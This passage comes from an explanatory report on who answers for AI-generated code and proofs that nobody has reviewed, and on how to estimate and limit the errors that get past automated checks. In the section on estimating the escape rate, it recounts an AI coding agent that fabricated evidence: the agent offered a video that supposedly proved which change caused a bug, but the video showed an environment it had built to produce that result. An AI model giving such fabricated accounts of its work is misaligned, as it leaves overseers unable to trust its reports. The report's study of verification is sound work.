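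After CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, an extreme lack of care that such caps often don't cover. Delta argued that testing the update on even one computer would have revealed the fault. A customer could make a similar argument against a company that released code without reading it, if a quick look would have revealed the error.

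In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. An ordinary program that an AI wrote might not count as an AI system, so the bill might not cover the storage company's program.

In the EU, the company that put its name on the product is usually liable when software that no human reviewed fails. In an American negligence case, the lack of review could itself be evidence against the company. Stanford Law School's commentary on StrongDM therefore goes too far in arguing that nobody knows who is liable. The commentary is more convincing about what customers can find out. A vendor could truthfully tell them that agents wrote the software, other agents tested it and its satisfaction score was above the threshold, but customers have no industry standard or audit method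 for deciding whether that is good enough.

According to the commentary, vendors might one day offer a warranty tied to such scores. Such a warranty would protect customers against common failures better than rare ones. Suppose StrongDM had promised that at least 95% of runs would satisfy the user. An intruder who got in on one run in a million would hardly affect the score, so the customer could lose everything without the vendor breaking its promise.

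### OpenAI's statement and the Leiden Declaration

A wrong proof seldom leads to a claim for damages, so in mathematics taking responsibility mainly means answering questions and correcting mistakes. When OpenAI announced ten AI-generated results in August 2026, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* stated that "we take responsibility for their correctness" but credited the arguments to the company's system. OpenAI argued that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the proofs came about.

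Two months earlier, a group of mathematicians and other scholars had published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. According to the declaration, responsibility for correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors", and neither credit nor responsibility should go to automated systems.

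OpenAI agrees with the declaration that a machine can't be responsible for a proof. They differ on credit, because under the declaration the same people should take both the credit and the responsibility. Separating the two makes sense, since an engineering firm can take responsibility for a calculation that somebody else did. But OpenAI's statement makes the company responsible without naming anyone who would explain a disputed step.

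The declaration also makes human authors responsible for citing earlier work completely and accurately, a responsibility that OpenAI's statement does not mention. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that the sphere-packing proof relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by the mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator, but presented it as new. Miller called this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas and mainly criticised the company's publicity. An OpenAI spokesperson repeated that the company took responsibility for correctness and said it would make small updates to the paper.

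OpenAI had taken responsibility for correctness, the aspect its filter covered best. Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but it can't establish who first thought of the argument. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that even for correctness, a mathematician still had to check whether the formal statement matched the intended one.

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reported that some of the papers in OpenAI's much larger October release later needed correction or withdrawal. Mathematicians normally answer for a wrong paper by withdrawing it, but somebody has to find the error first, and outside mathematicians had to do much of that work.

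### Who signs for code in the Linux kernel

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line. It requires the person who submits AI-generated code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it.

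It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting of maintainers. They agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools, and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it.

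The signature certifies only that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, not that the code is correct. The newer rule requires contributors to review AI-generated code, but maintainers can't see whether they have done so. Maintainers still know whom to ask when a patch goes wrong, and they can be more careful with that contributor's next one.

A project that follows this rule can't accept code from a factory like StrongDM's. It also can't accept a program that no human can review, however well it does on its tests.

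### Signing for what nobody can check

If people can't check an output, nobody can honestly sign a statement that they found it correct. They can still sign that they know which checks it passed and what those checks leave out, and that they decided to release it anyway. Others can test whether that statement is true, so the signer can be held responsible for something specific.

A mathematician could sign for the Riemann proof in this way without following its 17 million lines, by confirming that the formal statement is right and that several separate checkers accepted the proof. An engineer at the storage company could have signed that the tests covered new logins but not phones that were already logged in. Writing that down might have led someone to test the missing case. The Linux kernel documentation similarly requires an AI assistant to report explicitly when it could not build or test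 a bug fix. Aviation is more demanding, since engineers must qualify a tool before they rely on its unchecked output.

A signer also needs the power to refuse and the means to investigate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models addresses this need for systemic risks, large-scale dangers from the most capable models. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is sound. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't cover ordinary faults like the one in the storage program, but an employee who approves 240 changes a day lacks many of the same resources.

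The signer could rarely pay for a large loss, so the customer's compensation depends on the company's money and insurance. Stanford Law School notes that insurers set prices by categories they understand, and that software made without human review isn't one of them. A small company might accept full responsibility and still be unable to pay. The European Union allows, but doesn't require, its member states to set up schemes to compensate people when an insolvent company can't.

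## When deploying an unconfirmed output can be justified

People who favour deploying unconfirmed outputs argue that human reviewers miss errors too, and that a company can measure how many errors a filter lets through. If a filter lets through fewer errors than human reviewers do, requiring human review gives people worse products and makes them wait longer.

### Martin and Seemann on unread code

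Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write readable code, announced on July 23, 2026 that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote, because "that's the only way I can take advantage of their productivity". He relied instead on several kinds of tests, quality metrics and *mutation testing*, which makes small changes to a program to check whether its tests detect them. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing not reading the code to not reviewing a compiler's binary. An English request specifies a program less fully than source code does, but Martin said he trusted only a "properly constrained AI", so his case depends mainly on the constraints.

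*Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) reports that in August, Martin had an agent audit each finished task and was still reading its reports. He advised others to read them carefully, especially the parts about work not done. His agents did small tasks 10 to 20 times faster than he could, but he estimated his overall gain at fivefold after all the checks.

By September Martin had changed his practice. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes him as saying that agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness was obviated" (the harness was his system of constraints). He did not say that he had gone back to reading code. His confidence had shifted largely from the filter, where it rested in July, to the generator. A better generator lowers the escape rate, but Martin gave no error counts for either period, and Fowler found his posts frustratingly short on detail.

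The programmer Mark Seemann also changed his mind. In March, he argued in ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) that making language models responsible for testing does not solve the problem of knowing whether software works. By October, in *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026), he saw no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by language models. He reasoned that programmers have always misread code and forgotten to write tests, so such a process only has to be better than the human one, though he did not claim that it already was.

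Seemann imagines a process with fewer defects than any human one and adds, "Lower. Not zero." The number of defects also depends on how much code the process produces. If people release 1,000 changes and 4% are wrong, users encounter 40 errors, whereas if agents release 10,000 changes and 2% are wrong, users encounter 200. That is five times as many errors, even though each change is less likely to be wrong.

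### What a reviewer adds to a filter

Reviewers make mistakes, as the developers in Le and colleagues' study showed by contradicting one another. Goldsmith describes a June 2026 change to a public repository of the data company Snowflake, co-authored by GitHub's Copilot Autofix. The change removed a safeguard, so text that any outsider typed into a title could run as a command. According to Goldsmith, people had approved the change. Five days later, an AI agent from the security company Wiz exploited the flaw to get read access to internal projects. Wiz could not tell whether Autofix had introduced the flaw or only failed to notice it.

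A reviewer who makes mistakes can still be useful, because a company can use a filter and a reviewer together. Suppose 2% of the outputs that a filter accepts are wrong, and a reviewer would catch half of those. Reviewing 1,000 outputs at $50 each costs $50,000 and catches 10 errors, or $5,000 per error caught. Review is worthwhile if the average error costs more than $5,000, even if the filter alone is better than the reviewer alone. The threshold is higher if the reviewer also rejects correct outputs.

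According to threedots.tech, the risk of an outage is too great to skip reading code that runs a live service. Its example is a seemingly simple feature that took 50,000 lines of AI-written code, which is much harder to review than the same amount of human-written code. A proper review of that code would cost more than $50.

*Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes the best practical example of doing without review, a chip company called Centaur that didn't review code by default. In 2013 it had about 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that constantly generated and ran tests. About 80% of the machines worked on new tests and the rest repeated old ones. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

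Centaur shows that heavy testing can make routine review unnecessary, but its designers wrote the code themselves, so someone understood it. A processor also has a detailed specification of what each instruction should do, which makes the results of random tests easier to check, but few web applications have a comparable specification.

When no human can confirm an output, requiring human review would not help. The remaining options are to deploy the output, withhold it, or use a simpler one that people can check.

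### Weighing benefits against errors

Let *e* be the escape rate, *B* the benefit of deploying a correct output and *C* the cost of deploying a wrong one. On average, deploying an accepted output is worth

(1 − *e*)*B* − *eC*.

This is positive if

*e* < *B*/(*B* + *C*).

If a wrong output does eight times as much harm as a correct one does good, the highest acceptable error rate is 1/9, or about 11%. Stroebl and colleagues represent the same trade-off by penalizing wrong programs.

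The benefit of deploying an unconfirmed output depends on how much better it is than the best alternative. Suppose an unread program would be worth $50,000 if correct, and an error in it would cost $400,000. If the alternative is no program, deploying it is worthwhile only if the probability of an error is below about 11%. But if a simpler, confirmed program would be worth $45,000, the unread one would add at most $5,000, and the limit drops to about 1%.

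The rule also treats gains and losses as amounts that a company can add up and average. Sometimes that is a mistake.

**Irreversible harm.** Suppose the benefit of a correct output (*B*) is $1,000, the harm from a wrong one (*C*) is $8,000, and the escape rate is 10%. Deploying now is worth $100 on average, so the rule permits it. But if an experiment next month would expose every wrong output, and the delay would cost 5% of the benefit, waiting is worth $855 on average. The company should therefore wait if the harm is permanent, but if it could undo the harm, it could deploy now and withdraw the failures later.

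**Correlated harm.** Suppose 1,000 customers would each lose $100,000 if their program were wrong. If each has a different program with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10 will lose money, $1 million in all. If they share one program, there is a 99% chance that nobody loses money and a 1% chance that everyone does, $100 million in all. The expected loss is the same, but a company with $20 million could cover all the losses in the first case and only a fifth of them in the second. If it counted only what it could pay, it would also set *C* far too low.

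If nobody can set an upper limit on the harm, there may be no finite *C* to use in the rule. Even a finite average can be misleading when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the remaining one costs $50 million. The average is about $51,000, but a team that had seen 50 errors would have about a 95% chance of not having seen a $50 million one, and would then probably estimate *C* at $1,000.

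**Harm to people who did not accept the risk.** Seemann notes that the Danish traffic authority approved Tesla's driver-assistance system in June 2026 on condition that the driver remain responsible. The driver chose to use the system, but the pedestrians nearby did not. Even if the benefits outweigh the harms overall, that doesn't make it fair to put the harm on people who get none of the benefit. A better standard for them is that the system must not add to the risk they already face, though this doesn't settle who compensates them when it fails.

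### Estimating the escape rate

The weakest part of the argument for deployment is the claim that a company can measure how often bad outputs pass the filter when nobody has confirmed the outputs. Whether it can depends on why they are unconfirmed. If reading every output would cost too much, experts can examine a random sample of accepted outputs much more thoroughly than the filter did. If every output is too long for anyone to read, sampling doesn't help, and the company needs a separate automated check or problems with known answers.

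If experts examine 100 randomly chosen outputs and find three wrong, the escape rate is probably between 0.6% and 8.5%, which is below the 11% limit. But experts may be unable to decide about some outputs, and Wu and colleagues recommend keeping those verdicts in the results. If seven more of the 100 were undecided, counting them as wrong would raise the estimate to 10%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 18%. Because that range extends above the limit, the audit would no longer be enough to justify deployment.

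The last column gives the size of a random sample that, if it contained no errors, would show with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below the limit. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, more harmful errors require much larger audits.

| Cost of a wrong output | Limit on the escape rate | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 50% | 5 |
| 8 times the benefit | 11% | 26 |
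| 100 times the benefit | 1% | about 300 |
| A million times the benefit | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

Audits are most practical when mistakes do relatively little harm. The experts doing the audit also have to catch the errors. If they notice only 60% of wrong outputs, finding three in the sample suggests that it contained five.

Later outcomes can reveal errors that no expert would have found in advance. A team could track every change it released in March and count how many of those changes needed repair by September. This count is only a minimum for the number of faulty changes, and the team gets it after the harm has occurred. It may also be out of date if the team has changed models since March.

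The evidence for an unconfirmed output must not depend on the account of the model that generated it. *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes asking OpenAI's Codex agent to prove which change had caused a bug. The agent supplied a convincing video of a feature working before the change and failing after it, but the video showed an artificial environment that the agent had built to produce that result.

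*I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (Bouchery, 2026) describes a partial safeguard. An agent writes tests from a specification before it writes the program, then turns them into a script. The script runs without a language model, so the model can't falsely report a pass. Bouchery accepts that the result is only as reliable as the tests.

### Planted errors

A team can also test the filter on outputs known to be wrong, as in mutation testing. This doesn't require anyone to confirm the real outputs, but it measures the false positive rate rather than the escape rate.

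Suppose a filter passes 4 of 200 planted errors, or 2%. If 90% of raw candidates are wrong and every correct one passes, 1,000 candidates give:

- 100 correct outputs, all accepted
- 900 wrong outputs, of which 18 are accepted

About 15% of the accepted outputs (18 of 118) are wrong, which is above the 11% limit. A manager who heard that the filter misses only 2% of errors might still approve deployment.

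The team can estimate the base rate from the share of candidates that pass. If 11.8% pass, and the filter accepts every correct candidate and 2% of wrong ones, then 10% of the candidates must be correct. But the 2% estimate rests on only four planted errors that passed, and the true rate for such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. With a base rate of 10%, the escape rate could be from 5% to 31%, so the test doesn't show whether deployment meets the limit.

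Planted errors may also be easier to catch than a capable model's near misses, and the filter checks each one only once, whereas a model can keep revising. If the filter accepts 10% of the model's real errors instead of 2%, the escape rate in the example is 47%. Planted errors can also make the filter look worse than it is, because some planted changes don't affect what the program does and the filter is right to accept them.

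The best errors to plant are ones that the same generator has made on similar tasks, including some that got through the filter. But people can plant only errors they know about, so the test will omit any kind of mistake that nobody can recognise. Testing with planted errors can therefore help people reject a bad filter, but a good score doesn't by itself establish that a filter is safe for outputs people can't understand.

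### Relying less on confirmation

If a team can't estimate the escape rate well enough, it may be able to change the pipeline so that less depends on the estimate.

| Measure | What it improves | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proof supplied with the output | Lowers the escape rate | The proved statement may leave out something people need |
| Abstention | Lowers the escape rate among deployed outputs | Gives up some correct outputs |
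| Staged release with rollback | Lowers the cost of errors that show early | Does little about hidden or permanent harm |
| Runtime checks | Stops some wrong results from reaching anyone | Needs a way to recognise a wrong result and a safe fallback |

A proof is the strongest of these justifications when people can state exactly what they need. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) proposes that, for safety-critical software, a language model should draft code in a restricted form of Java, developers should write the requirements and rules, and formal verification tools should determine whether the draft meets them. Developers can then concentrate on the requirements instead of the code, though they must still notice if a requirement is missing.

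*Abstention* means delivering nothing when the evidence is too weak. In the earlier example, 900 easy programs had an escape rate of 0.5% and 100 hard ones had an escape rate of 42%. If the harm from an error is eight times the benefit *B* of a correct program, deploying all 1,000 has a net value of about 580*B*. Withholding the hard ones raises it to about 860*B*, even though that discards 58 correct programs. A team that applied the 11% limit to the overall escape rate, which was under 5%, would have deployed all 1,000.

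Sometimes people can check part of an output but not the whole. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 answers to each question in a set about medical images. Their method finds claims that several answers share or dispute, such as which organ an image shows, and checks the claims most likely to change which answer is chosen. In an idealised case with 64 answers that differ on six yes-or-no claims, six checks identify the right answer, whereas checking whole answers takes 60 checks to pick it more than 95% of the time.

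The method helped when the checks were reliable and separated the leading answers, but it always had to choose one. On PathVQA, one of the four benchmarks, none of the 16 answers was correct for 38.5% of questions. Better checks can't prevent errors on those questions if the system must choose an answer, but letting it abstain might.

A *staged release* gives the output to a few users first and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. A *rollback* restores the previous version. Suppose a fault would cost $1 million if it reached every customer, and the company starts with 1% of them. If it notices the fault at that stage and rolls back, the loss is $10,000. If it notices 80% of faults in time, the average loss per fault is $208,000, nearly all of it from the faults it misses. With a benefit of $125,000, the staged release raises the limit on the escape rate from 11% to about 38%.

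CrowdStrike's update crashed machines immediately, so a staged release could have stopped it early. But a timing leak in a password check would probably go unnoticed at every stage. Rolling back the storage company's program would not recover tax returns an intruder had already copied.

Goldsmith proposes letting agents work without human review if people can reverse the result or if it has to pass a check that can block it. The check must give the same answer every time, and no argument or label may change that answer. These conditions rule out a language model as the final judge, but they don't ensure that the check is adequate. The three tests of the sorting function at the start of this report would meet the conditions, and they passed a program that deleted payments. Goldsmith's requirement that a person read any change to the checks is better justified.

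A *runtime check* examines each result while the program is in use. For a sorting program, the check could confirm that the returned list is in order and contains exactly the original values, including duplicates. If a list fails the check, an older program does the sorting instead. Nobody then needs to understand the new program to know that a list it returns is correctly sorted. Few tasks have such a complete check. A runtime check on file access, for example, would need its own up-to-date record of who may open each file.

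The checking software can also be faulty. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) cites several bugs in Copilot, a language for writing runtime monitors (unrelated to GitHub Copilot). Because of one bug, Copilot generated C code that read outside the memory allocated for its data. Some systems also have no safe fallback when a check fails. An aircraft, for example, can't just stop in mid-air.

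### Aviation's rules for unverified tools

Aviation has had rules for relying on unchecked machine output since long before language models. DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft, and DO-330 covers the tools used to make and test that software. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration tells companies that follow this route to certification to meet the applicable objectives of both.

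A company developing aircraft software must *qualify* a tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required process if it does not verify the tool's output. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that qualification is meant to ensure that the tool works consistently, reliably and suitably for its intended purpose. Qualification applies only to a particular use of the tool on a particular aircraft system.

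The requirements depend on what the tool does and how much harm a software failure could cause. Level A software is the most critical, and tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) is the strictest. The table follows LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
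| Automates a check, and its result justifies cutting other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Automates a check and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Rapita Systems gives a code generator as an example of the first row. A language model that wrote Level A code would also belong there and need TQL-1 if nobody verified the code. The model's developer would have to specify what it should do and show that it does so for the intended use. This is feasible for a conventional code generator with fixed translation rules, but nobody knows how to trace a language model's billions of parameters back to such requirements.

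The model's training software would also face scrutiny. FAS, a forum on aviation software, explains in an informational paper that tools used to develop or verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. The trained model is the output of its training software, and nobody can verify it by inspection. If the company replaced the model, it would have to show again that the evidence still applies, a requirement poorly suited to models that change every few months.

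A generate-and-filter pipeline can avoid most of this. If the company fully verifies the code, the language model doesn't need qualification. A formal verification tool used on Level A software would need TQL-4 or TQL-5, depending on how much other work it replaced, and both are far less demanding than TQL-1. But the verification has to meet all of DO-178C's objectives, and passing a test suite meets only some of them. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* therefore presents its results as evidence towards certification, which would also require validated requirements, independent checks and a review of the whole safety argument.

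If a language model took over a verification step, such as reviewing the code, it would need qualification for that role. At TQL-5, the company might not have to qualify the training software, but it would still have to define which errors the model should find and show that it finds them. Planted errors could supply some of that evidence, though it would again be uncertain whether they resemble the errors that occur in use.

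AdaCore notes that DO-330 is not specific to one industry, so other fields can adopt it by setting their own criteria for when a tool needs qualification. Aviation's approach relies on evidence about how people built and checked the tool rather than on an estimated escape rate, which would be infeasible to measure at the reliability that Butler and Finelli considered. That evidence is much easier to produce for a small proof checker than for a language model.
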